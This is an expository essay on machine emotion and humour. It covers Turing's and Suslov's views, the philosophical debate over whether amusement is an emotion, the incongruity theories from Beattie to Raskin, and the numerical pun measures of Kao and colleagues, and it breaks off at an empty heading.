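# Whether a computer could be amused: machine emotion and the incongruity model of humour

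## The question and the distinctions it needs

Researchers who work on machine emotion ask whether a computer could have emotions, or at least states that function as emotions do, and how anyone could tell. Amusement, the state of finding something funny, is a good test case. According to the most widely held theory of humour, people are amused when what they encounter clashes with what they expect or believe, and a computer can register such a clash. If amusement consists only of handling that clash in the right way, an engineer could in principle build it into a machine. But if amusement also requires a body, a life in which things matter, or an inner feeling, a machine might produce jokes without finding any of them funny.

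The question is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the journal *Mind*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) defended the idea of thinking machines and listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including have a sense of humour, fall in love, and enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that most of these claims came from bad induction. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and fit for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that.

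Turing also suspected that many of the claims were really about consciousness. In a 1949 lecture, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson had held that no machine could ever feel pleasure when it did well or grief when one of its valves blew. At most it could give off the signs of such feelings, which Jefferson dismissed as "an easy contrivance". Turing observed that people who think this way will not be impressed by an explanation of how a machine could do something on the list, because the method must be mechanical and will therefore seem "really rather base". Anyone who proposes a mechanism for amusement should expect the same response. Turing replied to Jefferson that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The only way to know that another person thinks would likewise be to be that person, yet we credit other people with thought by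 "polite convention". He then discussed several items on the list, including enjoying strawberries, which he thought a machine might be made to do, though he called the attempt idiotic, but he did not return to humour.

The physicist I. M. Suslov noted that people commonly thought computers could not have emotions, and he proposed to begin with the simplest ones. He published his model of humour in *Biofizika* in 1992 and later posted it online as *Computer Model of a "Sense of Humour". I. General Algorithm* (Suslov, 2007). The model treats finding something funny as a malfunction in information processing, in which the brain must hurriedly delete a reading it has already accepted. Suslov thought it quite possible to write a program that would "laugh" in the same cases as a person, so long as the jokes relied on two meanings of a single word. He thought such a program would not be much more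 complex than the translation software of the day. For harder jokes, he expected psychologists and programmers to need many years to catalogue the images in an average human brain and the links between them.

A good deal hangs on the quotation marks around "laugh".

### Joking, recognising, laughing and being amused

Someone who asks whether a computer has a sense of humour may be asking whether it can make jokes, recognise them, laugh, or be amused, and each of these can happen without the others.

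Machines have made jokes for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence and Humour* (Wilks, 2021) describes early pun generators from Edinburgh, where Graeme Ritchie and colleagues wrote simple rules that searched large machine vocabularies. A program can make puns this way without finding them funny or reacting to them at all. The jokes of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are even further from amusement, since human scriptwriters wrote them. Turing had considered this kind of trick when he took Jefferson's "easy contrivance" to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of a person reading a sonnet.

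Recognising a joke is a matter of classification. A person who hears a worn-out joke for the tenth time knows it is a joke but may feel nothing. *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury*, a neurological case report, similarly separates "getting the joke" from mirth, the pleasure that follows. A program that labels sentences as humorous or not humorous does the classifying, but its designer need not have built in anything that corresponds to the pleasure.

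The clearest evidence that laughter can occur without amusement comes from epilepsy. Gelastic seizures are short, unprovoked fits of laughing that the patient cannot control. In *A clinical evaluation of gelastic and dacrystic seizures*, Bican Demir, Yılmaz Öz and colleagues (2022) reviewed video and brain-wave records from two Turkish epilepsy centres. Of 27 patients with laughing seizures, 8 laughed without mirth, 7 laughed with mirth and 12 only smiled. Another four patients had fits of both crying and laughing, and their laughter was also mirthless. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the seizures after the fact, so "without mirth" presumably rests on a clinician's judgement. The researchers nevertheless questioned the official classification of gelastic seizures as emotional seizures, because some patients showed the movements of laughing but no emotion.

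Healthy people also laugh at things they do not find funny. *Robert Provine*, a review of the psychologist's work, says that most of the laughter we produce "has nothing to do with humour". Provine observed people in ordinary conversation and found that they laughed mostly at remarks that were not meant to be funny, often to show affection or agreement, and that the person laughing was usually the speaker.

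Engineers have copied this social laughter. *Can a robot laugh with you?* describes a robot, ERICA, built to laugh along with the person talking to it. Five annotators listened to 268 recorded laughs and marked each as mirthful or social. The researchers used these labels for a model that chooses which type of laugh ERICA gives in reply, based on the sound of the user's laugh. ERICA can therefore give a "mirthful" laugh without having processed whatever was funny.

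Amusement can occur without a joke to recognise and without laughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes someone who searches everywhere for a pair of glasses and finds them on their own head. Nobody has made a joke, and a person alone in the house may well be amused without making a sound. Company has a large effect on laughter. *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children* cites a study in which students kept diaries for a week, and laughter was over 30 times more likely in company than alone. The diaries do not show how often the students were silently amused, and much of the laughter in company will have been the polite kind that Provine described. But it would be strange to conclude from the rarity of solitary laughter that people who read comic novels alone find almost nothing in them funny.

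### What an emotion includes

The glasses can also illustrate what people usually mean by an emotion. In *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*, Bonard (2024) works from a list of five components. The psychologists Klaus Scherer and Agnes Moors say that emotion researchers largely agree on these components.

| Component | What it is | On finding the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Evaluating the situation against one's goals and concerns | The search was pointless, and no harm has come of it |
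| Bodily change | Shifts in heart rate, blood pressure and the like | A slightly quicker pulse |
| Tendency to act | Readiness to do something | Giving up the search, perhaps wanting to tell someone |
| Expression | What shows in face, voice and posture | A smile or a snort |
| Feeling | What it is like to be in the state | A small, pleasant sense of the ridiculous |

Appraisal determines which emotion a person has. Psychologists introduced the idea to explain why one event can cause different emotions. A mouse in the kitchen frightens a person who appraises it as a threat and angers a person who appraises it as a nuisance. Similarly, someone who finds the glasses may be furious if they are about to miss a train, or frightened if they are worried about their memory. According to the theories that Bonard reviews, the brain evaluates within about a quarter of a second whether the event matters,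 whether it helps or hinders the person's goals, whether they expected it, who caused it, and whether they can cope. So even in humans, a central part of emotion is evaluation that people don't notice themselves making.

Researchers agree that the list describes typical cases, but not that any one item is essential. Philosophers call the question of which items are essential the "problem of parts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts the answers into three traditions, which take an emotion to be essentially a feeling, an evaluation or a motivation. An ordinary computer has no pulse or face, but that alone may not rule out amusement, since few people would deny that a paralysed person can be amused. If an emotion is essentially an evaluation, a machine looks like a reasonable candidate, at least once it has goals to evaluate things against. If it is essentially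 a feeling, a person cannot settle whether a machine is amused without also settling whether it is conscious.

### Functional emotion and feeling

It helps to have separate words for an emotional state and the experience of it. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* sets out the terms used by the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who calls emotions "functional biological states" and keeps the word "feelings" for our conscious experience of them. Without the word "biological", his description of emotions is close to what people now mean by a functional emotion, which is a state that serves some of the functions of an emotion in a system, whether or not the system feels anything.

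The philosopher Iwan Williams makes the same distinction in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The paper is about valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and counts humour among the states that have it. For Williams, functional valenced states are those with the same causal role as pleasant or unpleasant states in us, "whether or not they are consciously experienced". An investigator can look for that role before asking whether the state is conscious.

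Researchers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a functional emotion. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that one of their language models had internal representations of emotion concepts which affected its behaviour. They called these functional emotions and did not claim that the model felt anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, thought the label too generous. They require the state to interpret a situation flexibly, according to context, and then to reorganise processing for a while, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They do not require a face, a racing heart or even conscious feeling. By that standard, a program would not be functionally amused if a joke merely made it more likely to print "ha ha", but it would have a better claim if the joke interrupted what it was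 doing and redirected its attention for some time afterwards.

Williams doubts that there is one right place to set the bar, since nobody has established which features of the human role are essential and which are accidents of being human. The distinction is still useful. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues for a level of description between surface simulation and conscious experience, and functional amusement would belong there. ERICA's laugh is surface simulation. A functionally amused machine would have more than that, but it might still have no conscious experience.

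One can talk about functional emotions without accepting functionalism, which is a stronger doctrine. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes and effects, whatever material realises it. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) admits is simplified, is pain, defined as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be out of it, and wincing. On this view, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. A functionalist about amusement would likewise say that a machine is amused if it has the right state between the joke and the laugh. An opponent could accept every causal detail and still doubt that the machine felt anything.

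### Three theories of humour

To build such a state, an engineer needs an account of what it does, and philosophers have offered three. According to the superiority theory, which goes back to Plato and Thomas Hobbes, we laugh because we feel superior to other people or to our former selves. According to the relief theory of Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud, laughter releases surplus nervous energy. According to the incongruity theory, which James Beattie and Immanuel Kant put forward in the eighteenth century, we are amused when something violates our mental patterns and expectations.

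The superiority theory has trouble explaining why people laugh when they find the glasses they were searching for on their own head, since they are laughing at themselves as they are now. The relief theory explains this case better, because the effort of the search has suddenly become useless. But it doesn't explain P. G. Wodehouse's line "If it's feasible, let's fease it", which stirs up no emotion that needs release, and hardly any scholars still defend its account of laughter as a release of nervous pressure. The incongruity theory explains both cases and is now dominant.

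The incongruity theory also lends itself best to a computer model. A machine that laughed from superiority would need a sense of its own standing and would have to care about it. A machine that laughed from relief would need pent-up emotion to release, so on most versions of the theory it would already need emotions. Incongruity requires less. A program that predicts the next word of a sentence has expectations in a measurable sense, and a program can also hold two interpretations of a sentence and detect that they conflict. Wilks notes that attempts to model humour in AI have concentrated on incongruity.

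Noticing an incongruity cannot be the whole of amusement because, as Beattie already saw, violated expectations can also produce fear, disgust or anger. The philosopher Michael Clark proposed adding that the person must enjoy the incongruity, at least partly for its own sake. This is a sensible addition for people, though perhaps still too loose, since an audience can enjoy the ironies of a tragedy without being amused. But it makes amusement harder to attribute to a computer, because it puts enjoyment back into the definition, and Jefferson said no mechanism could feel pleasure. Somebody who wants to build an amused machine must then either explain the enjoyment as well or argue that amusement does not depend on it. Suslov argued that it does not, because he thought the pleasure of laughing was no more essential to a sense of humour than the pleasure of sneezing is to clearing the airways.

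## Whether amusement is an emotion, and whether it is a simple one

Some philosophers think that amusement is not an emotion. If they are right, a computer that found things funny would not help us decide whether computers can have emotions. Suslov started with amusement because he assumed it was one of the simplest emotions, and its simplicity needs checking separately.

### Belief, action and concern

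John Morreall made the best-known case that amusement is not an emotion in *Humor and emotion* (1983). He argued that, unlike standard emotions such as fear and anger, amusement need not involve belief, motivates no particular action and carries no practical concern.

Someone who fears a dog ordinarily believes that it might bite, but amusement often involves no such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a joke about a Polish astronaut who plans to fly to the sun at night to avoid the heat. A listener can enjoy this without believing that Poland has a space programme. But people are also frightened by films and cry over novels they know are fiction, so either those reactions are not emotions or an emotion does not always need a belief. Some amusement does involve a belief, since a person who laughs on finding their glasses on their own head believes that the glasses are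 there.

The point about action is better. Fear prepares us to flee and anger to attack, whereas a person laughing hard loses muscle control and can briefly do very little. Steinert (2017), in *Amusement and Beyond*, argues that amusement is an emotion but concedes that it has no clear tendency to act. He replies that many positive emotions lack one too, possibly because they don't arise in life-threatening situations, where evolution would have favoured a fixed response. Mobley (2021), in *An Ethics of Amusement*, concedes less and proposes two typical responses, laughing and telling somebody else. Laughing is doubtful, because the psychologist Nico Frijda defined an action tendency by the result it aims at, and amused laughter usually has no aim. The urge to tell somebody is more promising. In one of Mobley's examples, a brother and sister discover that someone has stuck googly eyes on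 every face in a pharmacy's posters, and they show their family photographs when they get home. But this urge isn't specific to amusement, since people are just as eager to pass on gossip.

Morreall's point about practical concern is harder to answer, and *L'Humor*, an overview of the philosophy of humour, singles out the same difference. In *Comic Relief* (2009), Morreall describes humour as a sudden change of mental state that would disturb us if we took it seriously. We enjoy it because we have disengaged from our ordinary concerns. A diner who spills ketchup on a shirt may fret about the shirt, or notice that the stain looks like a bullet hole and laugh. Thomas More, climbing to the scaffold, is supposed to have asked the executioner to help him up, adding that he could get down by himself. The joke depends on treating his own death as a small matter.

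But a person who sets a concern aside still has it. Mobley holds that we can find something funny only while we don't take it to be seriously threatening, painful, harmful, tragic or dangerous. If the diner had spilled sulphuric acid, the resemblance to a bullet hole would not have been funny. To tell a harmless spill from a dangerous one, the diner has to evaluate it against things they care about, and such appraisal is a central part of emotion.

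People's loyalties also seem to affect what amuses them. In *The Function and Content of Amusement*, Jones describes a study in which professors and students rated cartoons of one group throwing a pie at the other. Each group preferred the cartoon in which the other got the pie. This makes it hard to believe that amused people have left their concerns behind altogether. It doesn't prove that amusement includes a practical concern, since a loyalty could affect amusement without being part of it.

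The British philosopher Roger Scruton, in his essay "Laughter", also doubted that amusement is an emotion. He called amusement an "attentive demolition" of a person or something connected with a person, and thought that laughter devalues its object in the eyes of the person laughing. Morreall, by contrast, argued that we usually take no positive or negative attitude towards what amuses us. If Scruton is right about the devaluing, amusement contains a negative evaluation, and it looks more like an emotion than he supposed. But he is probably not right about every case, since we can be amused when Wodehouse turns "feasible" into "fease" without devaluing anyone.

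### The case for counting it

Sharpe (1975), in *Seven reasons why amusement is an emotion*, took the opposite side. Steinert, who agrees with his conclusion, mentions that amusement and the standard emotions all come in degrees, can spread from one person to another, and have outward signs that people can hide. Amusement is also pleasant, and emotions are generally pleasant or unpleasant. Most of these likenesses are weak evidence, since itches also come in degrees and are unpleasant, and yawns are also catching and can be stifled.

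Amusement still resembles emotions in one way, since we are amused *by* something just as we are angry *at* something, whereas an itch is not about anything. So amusement is not a mere sensation, and because it is pleasant, it is not a mere belief either. But ordinary enjoyment, such as enjoying a view, is also pleasant and about something, and Morreall thinks amusement is a kind of enjoyment.

Steinert and Mobley therefore apply a stricter test, taken from the philosophers Florian Cova and Julien Deonna. A state is a distinct emotion only if all its instances are directed at something, present their objects in the same way, feel alike, involve the same type of action tendency and serve the same general function. The problem with action tendencies is discussed above. As for feeling, Mobley asks readers to compare the pleasure of amusement with the pleasure of sun on the skin. The two do seem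 different, but this relies on introspection, and Morreall could accept the difference, since pleasures also differ from one another.

The function of amusement is unsettled. Mobley suggests that it shows people what they have in common and helps them bear frightening things. Steinert mentions a relaxed social atmosphere and the detection of mistaken beliefs as candidates. A state may have several functions, but these proposals differ so much that amusement cannot yet be said to pass the test. Most of the philosophical argument is about the remaining condition, how amusement presents its object.

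### Formal objects

An emotion presents its object as having a certain property, which philosophers call the emotion's *formal object*. When a swimmer sees a fin and fears the shark, the shark is the particular object of the fear and danger is the formal object. People also fear exams and heights, and in each case the fear presents the thing as dangerous. Anger presents its object as offensive, and sadness presents its object as a loss. The formal object distinguishes one type of emotion from another and sets the standard for whether the emotion fits. Fear of a tiny, friendly dog is misplaced because the dog poses no danger.

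Incongruity theorists have an obvious candidate for amusement. Michael Clark said outright that its formal object is the incongruous, and the philosopher Noël Carroll later said much the same. Steinert argues that they must be wrong:

1. The formal object of an emotion is an evaluative property.
2. Amusement is an emotion.
3. Incongruity is not an evaluative property.
4. So incongruity is not the formal object of amusement.

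He supports the third premise with a test from ordinary language. It is odd to say that Sancho Panza is cowardly but not bad in any way, because "cowardly" implies that something is bad. It isn't odd to say that two things are incongruous and that this is neither good nor bad. "Incongruous" is therefore a descriptive word, like "round", even if people sometimes use it to complain.

The third premise looks sound, but an incongruity theorist can reject the first. Steinert notices that his reasoning also applies to surprise. The usual formal object of surprise is the unexpected, and an unexpected visit may be welcome, unwelcome or neither. He infers that philosophers should reconsider surprise. One could just as well infer that epistemic emotions, which concern the state of one's own knowledge, need not present anything as good or bad. Amusement might then be an epistemic emotion like surprise,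 and incongruity could remain its formal object. But amusement is reliably pleasant, while surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so the theorist would have to explain the pleasure of amusement some other way.

Alternatively, the theorist can change the property. According to Mobley, a person sees whatever amuses them as "enjoyably incongruous", which is close to Clark's requirement that they enjoy the incongruity for itself. "Enjoyable" is clearly evaluative, so this version passes Steinert's test. But the theorist must still explain what sort of enjoyment is involved, since people also enjoy the incongruities of tragedy. The explanation can't simply be that the incongruity is amusing.

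Steinert's second argument is about when amusement is fitting. When we tell someone that a joke doesn't merit amusement, we usually admit that it contains an incongruity. If incongruity were the standard, we would also be admitting that the joke merits amusement. Some of these cases are about morals, since a cruel joke can be funny and still be wrong to laugh at. Jones also points out that when he doesn't share someone's amusement, he may call the performance "obvious", "predictable" or "old". Those complaints deny that anything unexpected happened. But a feeble pun can be new and contain a clash of meanings without being funny, and in that case Steinert's argument seems right.

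He thinks incongruity may still be part of the factual basis for amusement, much as the sight of the fin is part of the basis for fear. A program that detects incongruities would then be like a swimmer who has seen the fin but has not yet taken it for a sign of danger.

Steinert concludes that amusement cannot both be an emotion and have incongruity as its formal object. He gives up the claim about incongruity. Someone more committed to the incongruity theory could accept his reasoning and instead agree with Morreall that amusement is not an emotion.

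### What "simple" could mean

If amusement is an emotion, it might be a simple one because it has few components, because it appears early in evolution or childhood, because it requires no concept of oneself, or because a few information-processing variables are enough to define it. Suslov's argument depends on the last reason. The others are easily confused with it, but they give different answers about whether amusement is simple.

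Laughter is old. Chimpanzees and gorillas have a relaxed, open-mouthed "play face", accompanied by a panting call, when they wrestle or are tickled. The primatologist Jan van Hooff and others think that human laughter evolved from an ancestral version of this display, which signalled to a playmate that a bite was not serious. Rats respond to tickling with calls at around 50 kilohertz, far above human hearing. Samsonovich (2012), in *Modeling Social Emotions in Intelligent Agents Based on the Mental State Formalism*, cites research suggesting that these calls signal a positive state and work somewhat like laughter. But he found no documented evidence of a sense of humour in rats or any other nonhuman animal. Morreall makes an exception only for apes that have learned a language.

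So the laugh, and perhaps the pleasure of play, may be much older than amusement. Tickling in humans also suggests this. *Belief and the Basis of Humor* (1993) treats the laughter of someone being tickled relentlessly as a physiological effect, and the person may well be begging the tickler to stop.

Peekaboo is a better candidate for early amusement. Babies laugh at it before they can talk, and the game plays with an expectation by making a face disappear and come back. We can't easily tell whether the baby is amused or just delighted to see the face again. Even if it is amused, its amusement may differ from an adult's. The psychologist Thomas Schultz held that after the age of seven we need to fit the odd element into some scheme that makes sense of it, which suggests that younger children can enjoy an incongruity without resolving it. Suslov's mechanism, which replaces one reading with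 another, could perhaps treat "she has gone" and "she is here" as the two readings, but that assumes a lot about what a baby understands.

Babies laugh at peekaboo long before most of them recognise themselves in a mirror, so this laughter probably needs no concept of oneself. As far as anyone can tell, laughing when tickled and the play calls of rats don't need one either. Irony is more demanding, because a listener who hears "lovely weather" in a downpour has to keep track of somebody else's mind to realise that the speaker believes the opposite. Being amused to find one's glasses on one's own head requires some grasp of oneself as the person who has been foolish.

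Counting an emotion's components is a less helpful way to judge how simple it is. Amusement may have one fewer than fear, if it really lacks a tendency to act. But amusement at irony and amusement at a plain pun can both involve an appraisal, a smile and a feeling, so the count doesn't reflect the extra work of understanding the irony.

That leaves definition by a few processing variables. Suslov, who also discussed confidence and doubt, thought amusement was simple because he could describe it as something that happens when readings are processed. The description fits puns. It doesn't cover tickling, which involves no reading to replace, but that isn't a problem if tickling is not a case of amusement. It also fits irony, where the listener replaces the literal reading with its opposite. But a program would need to know a good deal about people to find that second reading, so the machinery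 would be much more complex than the definition.

### Samsonovich's classification

Samsonovich, by contrast, groups humour with jealousy, shame and other complex social emotions, rather than with basic ones such as joy and fear. His cognitive architecture, a design for organising an artificial mind, stores what an agent is aware of in separate "mental states". Each belongs to someone at some time, with labels such as "I-Now" or "He-Previous". In his model, fear can arise within one mental state, but humour needs three. In the first, another person holds a false belief and is unaware of something important. He acts on the belief, the result is unexpectedly bad, and in the second state he finds out. The third belongs to the amused agent, who watches and understands the whole episode.

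One of Samsonovich's examples is a joke about two hunters. One collapses, and the other calls the emergency services to say his friend is dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and the next sound on the line is a gunshot. Samsonovich's analysis starts from the surviving hunter, who is so anxious to do exactly what he is told that he brings about what he feared. He adds that the same pattern could produce compassion or resentment, depending on the observer's relation to the victim. This agrees with Mobley's point about threat and means that the pattern is not sufficient for amusement.

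Samsonovich and Suslov disagree less than their labels suggest. Samsonovich chose humour that involves understanding other minds because his architecture is built around modelling them, and he says that many jokes would not fit his pattern. A pun with no characters, for example, has no "He-Previous". The hunter joke also depends on two meanings of "make sure he's dead", so Suslov could describe it as replacing one reading with another. The two models describe different parts of how a listener processes the same joke. Samsonovich's work gives no reason to think that all amusement is complex, but it suggests that a machine built for double meanings would miss much of what people find funny.

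### If amusement is not an emotion

If Morreall is right that amusement is not an emotion, it would be a poor test case for machine emotion. An amused computer would not be evidence that computers can be afraid or jealous, and a proof that computers cannot have emotions would not show that they cannot be amused. At first sight this makes an amused computer easier to believe in, because on his view amusement lacks practical concern, which is one of the things people are most reluctant to attribute to a machine.

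Morreall's amused person has disengaged from practical concerns, as Thomas More did when he made light of his own death. A program with nothing at stake has no such concerns to disengage from. Morreall also thinks that only a rational animal can enjoy these mental shifts, so a machine would not qualify merely by lacking concerns.

Even if amusement is not an emotion, it still involves pleasure. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, defines mirth as a kind of pleasurable reaction that tends to lead to laughter if it is strong enough, and distinguishes it from taking pleasure in an incongruity. *The Good, the Bad, and the Funny* (2020) treats humour as a form of play, which people pursue for pleasure. Someone who accepts either view can call a machine amused without showing that it has emotions, but must still show that something pleases it. An engineer who agreed with Morreall would therefore have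 less reason to study fear and anger, and more to study pleasure and reward.

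## What incongruity is and how it can be measured

An engineer needs a definition of incongruity to build a detector for it. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have made that definition more precise since the eighteenth century, and in 2013 three cognitive scientists published a version that assigns numbers to individual sentences.

### Beattie, Kant and Schopenhauer

The idea is older than the word "incongruity" and appears in Aristotle, who advised public speakers to raise an expectation and then break it. His example was a line from a comedy about a man walking with chilblains beneath his feet, where the audience expected sandals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* notes that Aristotle also wanted the surprise to "fit the facts", so he may have had something like resolution in mind.

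According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Beattie was the first philosopher to use the word "incongruous" to analyse humour. In 1779 he traced laughter to "two or more inconsistent, unsuitable, or incongruous parts or circumstances" that the mind takes as united in one "assemblage". The parts must clash, but the person must see them as belonging together. For example, a bishop on a trampoline may be funny, although neither is funny alone. Suslov later drew on Beattie's definition, although it doesn't specify what makes two parts inconsistent.

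In 1790, Immanuel Kant treated the clash as something that happens over time. He described laughter as the result of "the sudden transformation of a strained expectation into nothing". In one of his examples, an Indian guest at an Englishman's table in Surat cries out in astonishment when froth pours from a newly opened bottle of ale. When the Englishman asks what is so astonishing, the guest replies that he isn't surprised the froth came out, but he wonders how anyone got it in.

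Kant insisted that the listener's expectation must turn into nothing, not into its opposite. Lippitt, in *Humour and incongruity*, complains that Kant never makes clear what this means. He suggests that the punchline shows listeners they have followed a path that leads nowhere, or at least not to where the joke ends. In his example, from the sitcom *Cheers*, Norm leaves the bar because he has promised his wife to pick up some Chinese food, which turns out to be food he spilled on the carpet that morning. But the expectation doesn't really come to nothing here, because a second meaning of "pick up" takes its place.

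Arthur Schopenhauer's version of 1818 fits Norm better. He held that we laugh when we suddenly notice a mismatch between a concept and an object we have placed under it. In one of his examples, prison guards let a convict join their card game, catch him cheating and throw him out. They follow the sound principle that bad company should be thrown out, but forget that a convict is supposed to be kept in. The object has to fit the concept from one point of view and glaringly fail to fit it from another. Schopenhauer added that the effect is stronger when the fit is better and the mismatch is worse, but he had no way to measure either.

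### Suls's two stages and Raskin's two scripts

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls described understanding a joke as solving a problem in two stages. The listener forms an expectation from the beginning of the joke, and the ending violates it. The listener then looks for a rule, which may be a fact about language, logic or the world, that makes the ending follow from the beginning. The listener is amused if they find such a rule and puzzled if they don't. On this view, people enjoy resolving the incongruity rather than the incongruity itself.

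The linguist Victor Raskin used *scripts* to explain what a text must be like to be a joke. A script is the ordinary knowledge people have about a situation, such as what happens when someone visits a doctor. *Something Old, Something New, Something Borrowed, Something Taboo* sets out his two conditions. The text must be compatible, fully or in part, with two different scripts, and those scripts must be opposite.

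Both accounts fit an old joke that Greengross and Mankoff (2012) reprint in *Inside “Inside Jokes”*. A patient asks in a bronchial whisper whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and tells the patient to come right in.

In Suls's terms, the listener expects an ordinary visit to the doctor. If the doctor is out, his wife should send the patient away, so her invitation makes no sense. The listener then searches for a rule that would explain it, and finds that a husband's absence is convenient for his wife's lover. This also explains why she whispered even though she didn't have bronchitis, and why the joke includes the seemingly irrelevant detail that she is young and pretty.

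In Raskin's terms, the text is compatible with both a script for visiting a doctor and a script for visiting a lover. The patient's whisper and question fit both. The wife's looks are irrelevant to the first, and her invitation fits only the second. The scripts are opposite because a patient needs the doctor to be at home and a lover needs him to be away.

Suls and Raskin identify the same two readings, but their analyses would lead an engineer to build different programs. Suls describes the steps a listener goes through, while Raskin describes a property of the finished text and leaves aside how anyone processes it. A program based on Suls's analysis would first have to form a wrong expectation, but one based on Raskin's could compare the joke with both scripts at once and label it correctly without forming any expectation.

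Salvatore Attardo and Raskin later extended the script theory to explain how jokes resemble one another. They described a joke by six "knowledge resources": the opposition of scripts, the logical mechanism that connects them, the situation, the target, the narrative form and the wording. Retelling the doctor joke with a plumber changes the situation, while translating it into French may change only the wording. The scheme can show that two jokes are nearly the same, but it doesn't measure how incongruous or funny either one is.

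### Putting numbers on a pun

To get such a score, Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, restricted themselves to puns on words that sound alike. In "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out," for example, they let the meanings of "hare" and "hair" stand for two interpretations of the whole sentence.

Their model treats each content word as either relevant to the meaning or noise. The probability of a relevant word depends on how closely it is related to that meaning, while the probability of a noise word depends only on how common it is. The researchers took word frequencies from a large collection of web text and asked 200 people to rate how related pairs such as "magician" and "hare" were, from 1 to 10. The model then calculates the probability of each meaning given the words on the page.

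*Ambiguity* is the entropy of those probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. With *w* for the words of the sentence and *m*ₖ for the possible meanings, the formula is:

Ambiguity = −Σₖ P(*m*ₖ | *w*) log P(*m*ₖ | *w*)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Two equally likely meanings have the greatest possible ambiguity:

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5) − (0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

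If one meaning has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, very little doubt remains:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Ambiguity can't be enough for a pun, because "I went to the bank" is ambiguous and nobody laughs at it. Kao and colleagues therefore added *distinctiveness*, which is high when different words in the sentence support the two meanings. In the example, "magician" supports "hare", while "mad" and "pulled" support "hair". Let F₁ be the probabilities of the different ways of dividing the words into relevant ones and noise if the first meaning is right, and F₂ the same if the second is right. Distinctiveness adds up how far each set of probabilities diverges from the other:

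Distinctiveness = Σᵢ [F₁(*i*) ln (F₁(*i*) / F₂(*i*)) + F₂(*i*) ln (F₂(*i*) / F₁(*i*))]

If the same words support both meanings equally, F₁ and F₂ are identical, so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. If "magician" instead has a 0.8 chance of being relevant under "hare" and a 0.2 chance under "hair", that word alone adds about 1.7 to the score.

The researchers compared puns with versions that an assistant had spoiled by changing one word, and with ordinary dictionary sentences containing the same sound-alike words. A hundred people rated how funny the sentences were. The table gives the results for one group. Funniness scores are standardised, so negative numbers are below average. The ambiguity scores appear to use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 0.693 instead of 1.

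| Sentence | Funniness | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 1.714 | 0.570 | 3.405 |
| The same sentence with "professor" in place of "magician" | 0.328 | 0.575 | 2.698 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | −0.400 | 0.055 | 2.791 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | −0.343 | 0.00003 | 3.920 |

Replacing the magician with a professor leaves the ambiguity almost unchanged but removes the word that supported "hare", so the sentence loses most of its humour. The last sentence has the highest distinctiveness of the four but isn't funny, because it has almost no ambiguity. The need for both ambiguity and distinctiveness is close to what Schopenhauer described, since each reading has to fit one part of the sentence well and another part badly.

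Across all 235 sentences, the relationship was much weaker. Ambiguity correlated with funniness at 0.33 and distinctiveness at 0.21, and together they accounted for about 14.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose two of the model's settings to fit those same ratings.

Kao and colleagues published a larger study in 2016, with 435 sentences that people rated from 1 to 7. It also included near-matches in sound such as "tooth" and "truth". According to Linglib, an online library that restates findings from linguistics as computer code, puns scored clearly higher than other sentences on both ambiguity (*t* = 7.89) and distinctiveness (*t* = 6.11), but among the puns alone, ambiguity had almost no relation to funniness (a correlation of 0.03).

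He, Peng and Liang (2019), in *Pun Generation with Surprise*, re-analysed data from this larger study using rank correlations. The correlations were 0.59 for ambiguity and 0.29 for distinctiveness across puns and non-puns together, and 0.00 and 0.27 among puns alone. So ambiguity helps to tell a pun from an ordinary sentence, and distinctiveness helps a little to tell a good pun from a poor one.

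He and colleagues also found that puns lose most of their humour when the expected word replaces the punning one. In one of their puns, a cow saves somebody's life and the speaker calls it "bovine intervention". Changing this to "divine intervention" still suggests both words, but the joke is largely gone. People gave such puns an average standardised rating of 1.13 and the altered versions 0.05. Ambiguity and distinctiveness did not reliably predict this difference, because neither depends on which of the two words appears.

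The researchers therefore measured how much more surprising the printed word is than its alternative, both given only the two words on either side and given the whole sentence. They reasoned that in a good pun the printed word should be very surprising next to its neighbours but less so in the full sentence. "Bovine" is odd before "intervention" but less odd in a sentence about a cow. The ratio of the two surprises correlated with funniness at 0.48 across puns and altered puns, compared with 0.18 for ambiguity. This measure takes account of Kant's broken expectation, which Kao and colleagues had left out. But it did not reliably separate better puns from worse ones, and He and colleagues concluded that no single measure worked across every kind of sentence.

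Kao and colleagues ignored word order, so their model gave a low score to a popular pun about actors who make one great film after another and are "on a role". The pun depends on the fixed phrase "on a roll". Sound matters too. *What's in a pun* reports that people found puns funnier when the two words sounded more alike, though only on two of the four measures of distance the researchers tried.

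People can also judge incongruity directly, without a model. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* used its researchers' own ratings of the incongruity of 50 puns, which predicted how funny participants found them. This method covers everything a reader might notice, but an engineer can't use it because a person still has to detect the incongruity.

### The charge of vagueness

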